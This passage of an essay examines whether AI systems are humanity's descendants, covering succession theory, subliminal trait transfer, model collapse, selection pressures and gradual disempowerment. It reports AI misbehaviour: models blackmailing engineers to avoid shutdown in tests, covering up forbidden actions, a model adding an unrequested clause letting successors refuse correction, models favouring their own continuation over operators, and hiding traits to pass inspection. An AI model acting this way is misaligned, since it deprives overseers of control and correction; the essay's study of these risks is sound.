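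But each generation can approve of the next without the first approving of the last. Suppose values lie on a scale, and each generation approves of any successor within 1 point of itself. If the first generation is at 0, the second at 1, and so on, the eleventh is at 10, and the first might be appalled by it. Connectedness works the same way, according to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare. If A is connected to B and B to C, A need not be connected to C. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity for survival, according to the same handout. The lecture notes *PHL471* mention his imaginary case of immortal bodies with shifting personalities, which is much like a family whose values drift.

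If Parfit's ranking holds for values too, our own approval of distant descendants should count for more than an unbroken chain of approvals. But requiring our approval may be too strict. Medieval people might well have disowned us, and few of us think their disapproval would have justified preventing the changes that led to us. A chain of approvals can also fail when successors can influence the people judging them. For example, an AI system that advises its overseers could win their approval for its replacement by changing what they approve of.

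### Seven cases

The table shows how these tests, and cultural inheritance, apply to seven cases. Each case concerns whether a successor descends from particular people: the adoptive parents, the parents of the edited child, the person whose brain was scanned, the writers of the training text, or the breeders of the llamas. For a distilled model, which engineers train to reproduce another model's outputs, those people are the writers of the other model's training text.

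| Case | Parentage | Continuity of mind | Closest continuer | Values | Cultural inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted child | No | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Gene-edited child | Yes | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Upload (original brain gone) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes, if copying a brain counts as learning |
| Two identical copies of an upload | No | Yes, both | No, they tie | Yes, at first | Yes, on the same condition |
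| Language model trained on human text | No | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Successor distilled from that model | No | No | No | Disputed | Yes, at second hand |
| Llamas bred for superintelligence | No | No | No | Depends on their upbringing | Depends on their upbringing |

No case passes every test. The adopted child and the gene-edited child differ only on the parentage test, so people who regard adopted children as fully their own are not applying that test strictly within the family. They may still apply it to humanity as a whole by requiring only human parents, which an adopted child has. Both children pass this wider test, and everything below them in the table fails it. It is probably the best version of the test for someone who wants to exclude AI systems.

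It is harder to find a test that includes both children and uploads but leaves out language models. Parentage excludes uploads, continuity of mind excludes children, and cultural inheritance can include both but also lets in language models. Of the tests in the table, only shared values could work, and whether it does depends on what the models turn out to value.

The distilled model may, however, have a good deal of mental continuity with its teacher, because its dispositions come directly from the teacher's. A machine lineage could therefore be tightly connected from one system to the next but only loosely connected to the people at its start.

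A reader of Hanson's blog asked whether he would count super-intelligent llamas as our descendants if people had engineered them and looked after them. In the broadest sense they would be, because they would owe their existence and intelligence to people. Hanson argues in his Quillette essay that most human "genes" are in culture, and on that view the answer would depend on the llamas' education. They would inherit a lot from us if they grew up with human language, law and jokes, but very little if they grew up without human contact, however intelligent they were.

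I suspect few people would think of well-educated llamas as their grandchildren, which is awkward for both sides. If sharing our culture is enough to make something our descendant, the llamas qualify as much as AI systems do. And anyone who rejects AI systems for their unfamiliar brains should find the llamas easier to accept, because llamas are mammals with brains built on the same plan as ours.

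### When one system becomes two

Two identical copies raise a practical problem that the table leaves open: which of them gets something that only one can have, such as a job or a bank account? Ilya Shkrob of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, looks at how much we can settle before choosing any test of identity. Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, draws a system's history as a diagram. Each point is a state, such as a saved version of a model. Each arrow is a modification, such as further training, distillation, copying or shutdown. At each state, the analyst lists the features to follow, such as honesty under pressure. Shkrob calls these features continuations, and asks four separate questions about them:

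- Which are *admissible*, meaning that the analyst's description includes them at all?
- Which are *compatible* with a modification, meaning that they could descend from a given earlier feature through that change?
- Which are *recognised*, meaning that whoever is in charge counts them as carrying on the identity?
- Which are *realised*, meaning that they exist in the history that actually happened?

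Suppose an AI system is authorised to spend a hospital's budget. The analyst lists this authority as a feature, which makes it admissible. If engineers make two copies of the system, the authority of either copy could descend from the original's, so both are compatible. The hospital's board may recognise only one copy, and if the engineers never switch the other on, only one is realised. People arguing over whether AI systems are "really" our descendants often confuse the factual question of whether human traits have passed into a system (compatibility) with the question of whether to count the system as an heir (recognition), which is partly a decision.

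Shkrob then classifies what happens to a feature along a path of modifications. Write g for the feature and L₀ = {g} for the starting set. After each modification, the next set, L₁, L₂ and so on, contains every compatible descendant of the members of the set before it. The feature has one of three statuses:

- *Dead*, if any of these sets is empty.
- *Preserved*, if every set has exactly one member.
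- *Diluted*, if no set is empty but at least one has several members.

A dead line stays dead because it has no members left to produce descendants. A line counts as "diluted" once it has branched, even if both copies are exactly as honest as the original. It still counts as diluted if somebody later deletes one copy, but it counts as dead if somebody deletes both.

In the hospital's case, engineers make two copies and retire the original. L₀ is {g} and L₁ is {g₁, g₂}, so the authority is diluted. The copies have identical programs and the engineers plan to treat them identically, so swapping the names g₁ and g₂ throughout the description leaves its structure unchanged. A purely structural rule uses only the pattern of states, features and links, not names, so it must give both copies the same verdict. It can recognise both, recognise neither, or leave both undecided.

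The same thing happens in algebra. The polynomial x² + 1 doesn't factor over the real numbers, but over the complex numbers it factors into (x − i)(x + i). Swapping i and −i changes nothing in the algebra, so mathematicians who want "the" square root of −1 have to pick one arbitrarily.

Shkrob connects the result to ties in closest-continuer theories. Nozick's theory, applied strictly, gives the verdict "neither", and Parfit's view of what matters gives "both". Both verdicts respect the symmetry. But if the hospital insists on exactly one budget-holder, it has added a demand that the structure doesn't contain, and it needs something else from outside to meet it. Shkrob lists the options:

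- Add detail to the description, such as a later modification that one copy's authority would survive and the other's would not.
- Adopt a rule that names a copy, for example the one launched under a particular deployment record.
- Change what is up for decision, for example by running only one copy.

Any of these will pick out one copy, but none of them shows that the choice is a good one. For example, if one copy runs in Ohio and the other in Finland, it is still fair to ask why location should matter.

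How well copying protects a line also depends on when the engineers make the copies. Shkrob measures a line's strength by the smallest number of later failures that would end it. If the engineers copy the original straight away, the number is 2, because both copies must fail. If they train the original further before copying it, the number is 1, because a failure in that single retrained version ends the line however many copies they had planned.

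The framework requires the analyst to supply the features and the links between them, and none of its theorems can establish that a copy is honest. Exact symmetry needs exact copies with matching futures, but two models trained by the same recipe from different random starting points are at best roughly alike. The rule of recognition also stays fixed, whereas the gradual values test has a new judge in every generation. Shkrob regards changing rules as coherent but doesn't cover them.

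The framework's most serious gap for human descent is how it handles merging. If two features become one, it classes both as preserved, even though the difference between them is lost. Shkrob sketches an extension for successors that combine several predecessors but does not prove that it works. The present version therefore does not properly cover an ordinary child, who has two parents, or a language model that learned from the writing of millions of people.

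## What AI systems inherit from people and from earlier AI systems

Hanson's case that AI systems are our descendants rests on the factual claims that AI systems take on human culture and that they will pass it on to the systems they help to build. No definition of "descendant" can establish either claim. Because both concern cultural inheritance, "descendant" here means a system that got some of its traits by learning from earlier people or systems. Developers already train models on text by people and by other models, so there is some evidence on both claims.

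### What comes from human text

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which engineers adjust a neural network until it predicts well what comes next in a huge amount of text, mostly by human writers. Hanson credits engineers with making AI systems human-like on purpose, but much of the inheritance seems to happen without that intention. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, assistants such as Claude appear to behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to work to instil this. Claude once promised to bring Anthropic employees their snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie, though presumably nobody had trained it to say that.

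Human culture also includes many stories about dangerous computers. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in tests using fictional scenarios, Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the cause was largely pretraining, together with gaps in the later safety training. They think that when the safety training hadn't covered a situation, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as the AI in such a story would. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model can inherit harmful behavior from human culture, so inheritance alone is not very reassuring.

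What AI systems inherit from people is also incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports the view of Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and others that large models produce "lossy" versions of the texts they learned from, losing detail as a compressed photograph does. Some of what AI systems learn doesn't come from people. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a move that it estimated a human would make one time in 10,000. It had found the move by playing against itself.

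### Choosing which values to pass on

Pretraining passes on both good and bad traits, so developers follow it with fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples that they choose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company is aiming for and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of teaching Claude not to misbehave, using three fictional tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The obvious method was to train Claude on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. This worked badly until the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. The most efficient training data was quite different from the tests. In it, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The amounts of text below are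 in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

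The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. This matters more than the low score in the tests, because a model can learn to pass a test without learning much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on scenarios like the tests, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

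In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward good outputs. Yet the models sometimes answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and even Claude Opus 4.5 still did this. The gap is similar to that of Carlsmith's accountant, who knows what clients find fair but doesn't care about fairness.

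What a model learns from fine-tuning also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. So even a developer who completely controls the fine-tuning doesn't fully control what the model learns from it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, similar to what the Price equation does for populations.

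Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, gives a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) than Kutasov and colleagues did seven months earlier. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. The two accounts are compatible, since some training methods can generalise much better than others and still leave many situations uncovered.

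Hanson's first claim is therefore well supported for knowledge, language and manners, which models learn from human text. It is much weaker for values. Models can inherit decent behaviour, but developers can't yet rely on it in situations unlike those in training.

### Hidden traits

The second claim concerns what models pass to other models. The simplest way for this to happen is distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that students can pick up traits from outputs that seem to have nothing to do with those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats the experiment in four steps:

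1. Tell a model that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher produce something unrelated, such as lists of numbers.
3. Throw away any output that refers to owls, even subtly.
4. Take a fresh copy of the original model and fine-tune it on the remaining lists.

In the original experiment, a student model trained only on number lists from a model that had been told to love owls also developed a preference for owls. A control student learns from the number lists of a model that was not given that instruction.

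Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the student and teacher starting with the same weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Under suitable conditions, training the student to produce numbers more like the teacher's also moves the rest of its behaviour towards the teacher's. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a preference can pass from a teacher model to a student without kinship between them, but that kinship makes a great difference. They mainly used small models with 160 million weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student. The median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models started from different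 weights and read their pretraining text in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, and their median gain was 0.8 points. An effect that small is easy to miss, which may be why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo.

Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the teacher's numbers carries the preference. They replaced the numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number appeared. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in three versions of one small model, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models. So in some models, slight differences in how often the teacher produces certain numbers may be enough to pass on its preference for an animal.

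Other results suggest that the channel is unreliable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on a shortcut called LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model, so the disagreement is unresolved.

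The effect can also depend on a single sentence in the model's instructions, and a trait that depends on one is unlikely to be inherited for long. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, under instructions saying that the Qwen model was ChatGPT. With the same instructions, the trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to questions about animals. The rate fell to 13.0% without any instructions and to 0.9% when the instructions said that it was Qwen.

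The copying can also be inaccurate. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested favourite colours among other traits, student models sometimes moved further towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own. Developers may also learn to block the copying. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding and preventing hidden transfer that does not require knowing the trait in advance, although its experiments used only one model.

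These experiments support part of Hanson's second claim, since they show that one model can pass traits to another without anyone intending it. But a teacher model can pass on its accidental quirks just as well as traits it learned from people, and the transfer works best between closely related models.

### After several generations

Subliminal learning takes one round of training. Over many rounds, models that learn from earlier models' outputs get steadily worse, a different problem that researchers call model collapse. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), each generation of a small neural network learned only from text the previous one produced. By the sixth generation, coverage of rare words had fallen to 4% of the starting level. When 30% of the training text was fresh, coverage settled at about 41%.

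Nettle's simulated singers lost the details of their songs in much the same way. Rare words are only a rough stand-in for culture, but unusual ideas, minority customs and little-known facts probably also appear rarely in training text, and would be among the first things lost. Preventing this loss requires fresh text, which is a problem for anyone who expects machines to carry on our culture alone, because the machines would need a source for it. A library of old human writing would help. New experience of the world would also help by keeping the machines well informed, but it wouldn't necessarily keep them like us.

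The same paper also tested a pretrained language model. Researchers reset it to its original weights before each round, so it kept knowledge that did not depend on the chain. A machine lineage can therefore preserve what it inherited by restarting from an early ancestor, which biological lineages can't normally do.

Real model families also change in a consistent direction. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share and adapt each other's models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 descendants in a tree spanning five generations. The study treated each model's published description, including its licence, languages and task, as its DNA.

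Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings were more alike than parents and children. Random mutation would produce the reverse. If each child keeps 90% of its parent's traits and changes the rest at random, it matches its parent on 90% of traits, but two siblings match on only about 81% (0.9 × 0.9). For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, they must tend to make the same changes.

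Adapted models drifted towards supporting only English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'. The licence changed in 15% of cases and the task in 23%. Human developers made these changes to suit their own purposes, and we can't judge a model's honesty from its licence. Still, the family trees show that a machine lineage can change quickly and in one direction when the same pressures act on every branch.

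### When models help to make their successors

AI systems now write some of the material that shapes other AI systems. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Claude wrote the effective advice. It drafted and improved the users' dilemmas, wrote responses, and then rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the final rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Claude's writing carried values that people had written down into the training of another model, which behaved better as a result. This is the best evidence for Hanson's second claim, although people had chosen the values and checked the results.

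A model may also add something of its own to its successor's training. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would make another model more willing to accept correction. Claude added an unrequested clause that let a model refuse to carry out "a change it finds abhorrent with its own hands". The model trained on these documents never consented to objectionable retraining. Lundqvist calls this evidence highly anecdotal, and the clause may not explain why the model never consented. But the case shows how a preference could enter a successor's training unnoticed by the person in charge.

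AI systems can also pass ideas to each other while running, as people of the same generation do. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea to spread, such as a deep love of whales. Other agents sometimes adopted the idea and wrote it into memory files that would remain after the conversation. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning made agents almost immune. In one trial about the welfare of AI systems, an agent wrote that its group's ideas would reach later models through their training data: "We are not just agents; we are ancestors." The researchers had set the theme, so this isn't evidence of a lasting ambition. But language models' writing does shape the data used to train future models, as *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) notes.

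In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked models directly what they would do with a successor. They trained separate versions of five models with public weights to use "I" to mean the model's weights, a single running process, its whole model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, none of which expressed a wish to survive or to have successors.

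In the test, the model has built a more capable successor and is about to retire. It can train the successor as its own continuation, have it obey the old model ahead of the human operator, or have it follow the operator. The average choices, in percent, were:

| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Obeys old model first | Follows operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Weights | 11 | 4 | 85 |
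| Running process | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| Model family | 48 | 8 | 43 |
| Goal | 44 | 10 | 46 |
| Preferences | 43 | 17 | 41 |

The versions whose "self" could survive in a successor chose continuation most often. A new model can share a family, a goal or a set of preferences with the old one, but it can't be the same running process. In a further test, each version could change the mix of training examples that would teach the successor what "I" means, and it gave the largest share to its own view between 67% and 88% of the time.

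Even models without the special training sometimes favoured successors like themselves. When one of these models was the last holder of its preferences and had to choose what its successor would get, it passed on its own preferences about 98% of the time. But that question didn't let the model leave the decision to the operator, which the same models did 96% of the time when they could. The 98% therefore probably reflects the available answers more than a strong drive to reproduce.

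All these results come from multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, with one training run for each version, and no model built anything. They still suggest that a model's readiness to pass itself on is easy to change, since 1,200 dialogues raised the choice of continuation from 4% to nearly half. They also expose a gap in Hanson's argument. The preference versions were taught that they were their preferences, "whatever they are", and a model like that would pass on any other values as readily as human ones.

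Hanson's second claim is thus true of traits in general but unproven for human culture over many generations. In the most successful transmission of values so far, people wrote the constitution and tested the models that learned from it. Nobody has yet shown that successive AI systems would keep those values if people stopped doing either.

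## How control could pass from biological to machine lineages, or fail to

In this section, a lineage has control if its members make the important decisions about resources, weapons and laws, and can reverse them. Control is separate from inheriting human traits. AI systems could carry on human jokes and algebra while people still made these decisions, or could take over the decisions after inheriting almost nothing. "Descendant" means a later member of either lineage, however it came about and whatever it values.

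Control could pass to machines without a robot uprising, through competition or delegation. In competition, machines would earn more and multiply faster than people until people had little influence. In delegation, people would hand over decisions because machines decide better, and later find that they can't take them back.

### Competition

A person takes nine months to gestate and about 20 years to raise, and inherits only half of each parent's genes. Anyone with enough computers can copy a trained AI system exactly, as often as they like, and update all the copies at once. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) adds that microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so a machine might do the equivalent of 11 days' thinking each second. This probably overstates the speed advantage, because a language model performs billions of operations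 for each word it produces, but the advantages in copying and updating don't depend on that comparison.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will act on AI systems and tend to make them selfish. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: things vary, pass on their differences and spread at different rates.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Companies adapt them to different jobs, so they vary. Developers build new systems out of old ones and reuse training data, so traits carry over, as in the model families on Hugging Face. Customers buy some systems more than others. A stricter version of the conditions requires a trait to covary with the amount of information an individual leaves behind, and to be partly responsible for that covariance. This adds a causal requirement to the selection term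 of the Price equation.

AI systems can spread because they are useful, but also because they only seem useful or are hard to switch off. In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable, so it will sometimes do better and other companies will copy it.

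A small advantage can quickly produce a majority if generations are short. Suppose the unscrupulous agents start as 1% of the total and leave 5% more copies than the others each time companies replace their systems. They would become the majority after 95 rounds. That would take less than two years if companies replaced their systems every week, but almost 2,400 years at 25 years per human generation.

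Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. An AI system that takes over somebody's job can count as selfish in this sense. This broad definition makes it easier to conclude that AI systems will be selfish, but the conclusion is less frightening, because word processors that replaced typists also count as selfish. The alarming conclusion, that AI systems will deceive people and resist being switched off, follows only if selection favours those traits in particular.

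### Minds that never stop working

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined a world of uploads that can copy themselves and edit their own minds. Competition in that world destroys nearly everything worth having, even though no machine lies or cheats.

In one version, the uploads find that standard software does some mental tasks more efficiently than their own minds. They replace one part after another, and may eventually replace whatever made them conscious. In another version, the minds stay whole, but those that work all the time come to outnumber those that stop to enjoy themselves, because an upload that spends a tenth of its time on music has less time to make copies of itself. Humour, music and good conversation may have spread among our ancestors partly because they signalled a healthy and clever brain, but an employer who can inspect a mind directly doesn't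 need the signal.

Such an economy might produce an enormous amount with nobody left to enjoy it. Uploads start with human memories and values, so they are about as faithful as machine heirs could be. Bostrom's scenarios suggest that competition can later remove human values from even these heirs.

Bostrom thought that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, could reliably prevent this, because it could tax or forbid the most ruthless ways of multiplying. A national government would have more trouble, because any country that allowed unlimited copying would outgrow those that didn't. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), Bostrom allowed that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. Having no rivals could let a good one solve coordination problems that might defeat a world of many independent powers, but it would also make a bad one hard to remove.

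People who expect strong government to continue are less worried. If states can still enforce their laws, they can limit how hard digital minds compete, much as they now limit what airlines may do to cut costs. Hendrycks, too, wants governments to limit competition, and notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years under close regulation. He also proposes an AI "Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would join forces against any system that tried to seize power. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others together, or if the members colluded against people.

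The airline example works best inside one country, where airlines answer to the same regulator. Two governments racing to build military AI have no regulator above them. They would need a treaty that each could trust the other to keep, or something closer to Bostrom's singleton.

### Domesticated machines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, because they vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But people chose which dogs would breed, and in many breeds they chose gentle, obedient ones and killed those that attacked people.

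Boudry and Friederich explain the difference using Darwinian spaces, an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Each dimension of such a space measures one way a process can resemble a textbook case of natural selection, such as how accurately things copy themselves or how smoothly fitness changes as traits change. Lewontin's conditions are only the minimum for natural selection. A computer virus that spreads without mutating is a marginal case, and so is an empire, which can grow by taking from its neighbours but has no clear offspring.

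AI development differs from textbook natural selection in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so traits spread between lineages, and engineers can make large changes all at once. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people select AI systems with foresight. Like breeders, they can deliberately keep traits that blind selection would remove for hindering survival and reproduction.

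On one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated as long as developers decide which ones to build, copy and release. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and AI systems that an army bred to kill would also be domesticated.

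Breeding can easily reverse a small advantage. In the example of the unscrupulous agents, each leaves 1.05 copies for every copy a law-abiding agent leaves. If inspectors find and withdraw 5% of the unscrupulous agents in each round, the figure falls to 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and the trait slowly dies out.

Hendrycks anticipated this reply. He argued that people do choose which AI systems to copy, but competition limits their choices, because a company that insists on scrupulous agents may lose to one that doesn't. If that is right, artificial selection will favour much the same traits as natural selection.

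According to Boudry and Friederich, competition need not make products more dangerous. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights and regulators require them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter account for general readers, Boudry (2025) adds that even hostile governments have no use for an AI system that turns against its makers.

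These examples are reassuring about dangers that customers can see and would suffer themselves. A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own passengers. An AI agent that breaks the law without getting caught may please its customer while harming somebody else. Regulation can still help, but with less support from the market. Boudry and Friederich mention other differences, including that AI has many more uses than a reactor, so regulators will struggle to list the ways it could go wrong. Engineers also can't see clearly why a neural network does what it does. People can sometimes get the traits they want without such understanding. Breeders who knew nothing of DNA produced gentle dogs, though potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

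Unlike a dog, an advanced AI system might know what its breeder is looking for, and it could then behave well until it had passed inspection. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to a purely Darwinian argument, but undesirable traits can have other origins. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's blackmail in tests largely to pretraining, so AI developers may have some undesirable traits to remove from the start. If the unscrupulous agents learned to hide and inspectors caught only 1% of them, the figure would be 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, which is above 1, so the trait would spread again.

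The two sides are closer than they seem. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems competing freely, without human supervision, would be very dangerous. Boudry says that working on the paper left Friederich less worried about evolution producing selfish AI, though still worried about other disasters. Boudry now takes the evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

### When AI systems choose their successors

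Domesticated animals go feral when they escape and breed without human control. AI systems could do the same by copying themselves onto other computers without permission. If the copies also varied, natural selection could begin in earnest.

Systems could also leave domestication without escaping, if developers let them design and approve their own successors. Boudry and Friederich doubt that this would lead to blind evolution, because superintelligent systems would presumably plan their own development instead of leaving it to slow, wasteful trial and error. This is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks, but people would still have lost control of the machine lineage if AI systems decided what their successors would be like, however carefully the systems chose.

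The answer also assumes that the systems can coordinate. People have foresight and still get into arms races that most of them would prefer to avoid. Many separate AI systems, each planning intelligently for itself, could end up in the competition that Bostrom described.

| Situation | Who decides which systems get copied? | Is the selection blind? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to choose what they want | People | No |
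| Developers must match their rivals | People, within limits that competition sets | Partly |
| AI systems design and approve their successors | AI systems | No, unless competition forces their choices too |
| Escaped systems copy themselves | Nobody, or the systems themselves | Yes, unless the systems plan ahead |

Developers could move from the top of this table towards the third row without deciding to. Claude already writes and revises some of the text that trains other models, and in Lundqvist's anecdote it added a clause that nobody had asked for. If a developer approves a new model because of tests that the current model wrote, ran and summarised, the developer still formally controls reproduction but relies on the current model to evaluate its successor.

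In Hao and Ho's hypothetical handover, models nearly always left the decision to the human operator, so current models don't seem inclined to take it over. But a little extra training changed this, so the tendency may not last through many generations of models training models.

### Delegation

Domesticating machines won't stop people from delegating to them, because people will most readily hand decisions to machines that are gentle and reliable. Each step of the handover can be sensible. Suppose an AI system gets one decision in 1,000 wrong. A human reviewer catches half of its mistakes but also overrules one in 500 of its correct decisions. Over 1,000 decisions, the reviewer prevents half a mistake on average and adds about two. A manager who judges only by the number of mistakes will remove the reviewer. The system's rare mistakes may be far worse than the reviewer's, but the manager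 may not have seen one yet.

Hendrycks expects companies to hand control to AI systems in stages. Staff check the system's work carefully, find nothing to correct for months and stop checking. They replace detailed instructions with broad goals, and then give the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. The pressure to hand over control is greater in a war. If commanders were sure they would lose unless they gave their machines more freedom, many would do it even if it brought a 10% chance of losing control of the machines.

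Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many separate decisions like these could leave humanity without control, even without a sudden leap in AI or any machine plotting against people. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, labour income has been around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments educate their citizens and listen to them partly because citizens pay taxes, work in government and serve in the army.

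If machines did nearly all the work, governments would have less reason to serve their citizens. People could still vote and shop, but their wages would shrink, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies. The closest existing examples are rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or something similar and so depend less on their citizens. Automating armies and police forces would also remove a more basic safeguard, because soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator has to keep them reasonably content.

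Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Relative disempowerment would be easy to overlook, since life might be improving by most ordinary measures.

People might notice and try to take the decisions back, but several things would make this hard:

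- A company or country that returned to slower human decisions would fall behind its rivals.
- People stop training for work that they expect machines to take over, so there might be nobody skilled enough to resume it.
- Companies that profit from AI can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve the problem, because each owner would still have good reasons to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The process also weakens the common hope that cleverer descendants will take care of things. MacAskill's condition for handing over control was that the successors do better by our own standards, but people who have handed over most decisions gradually lose the ability to judge whether the machines do better, and the power to act if they do worse.

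In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts like this leave out how people would react. In these accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people have always interpreted, resisted and redirected new technologies. Expectations can also change events, as when a bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect machines to take their power may act before the machines can take it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could be as important as the technology.

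Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition, but they expect economic pressure and company money to weaken it. Their account suggests that opposition would work best early on, when people have the most bargaining power because employers still need them, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see. Opposition could also backfire, since a government that feared unrest might buy automated police. Jedlička therefore gives good reason to doubt that people will lose control smoothly and quietly, but less reason to think they will keep it.

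### Who handles dangerous technology in 2026

People and machines already share the work of handling dangerous technology. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes an example involving HAWK, an experimental method for signing digital messages so that the recipient can check who sent them. An international team developed HAWK to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST was considering it, and it had survived two years of expert review.

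Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK, but they had not settled whether anyone could find such a symmetry. One copy of the model gave up on the idea too soon. Another worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to about 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break.

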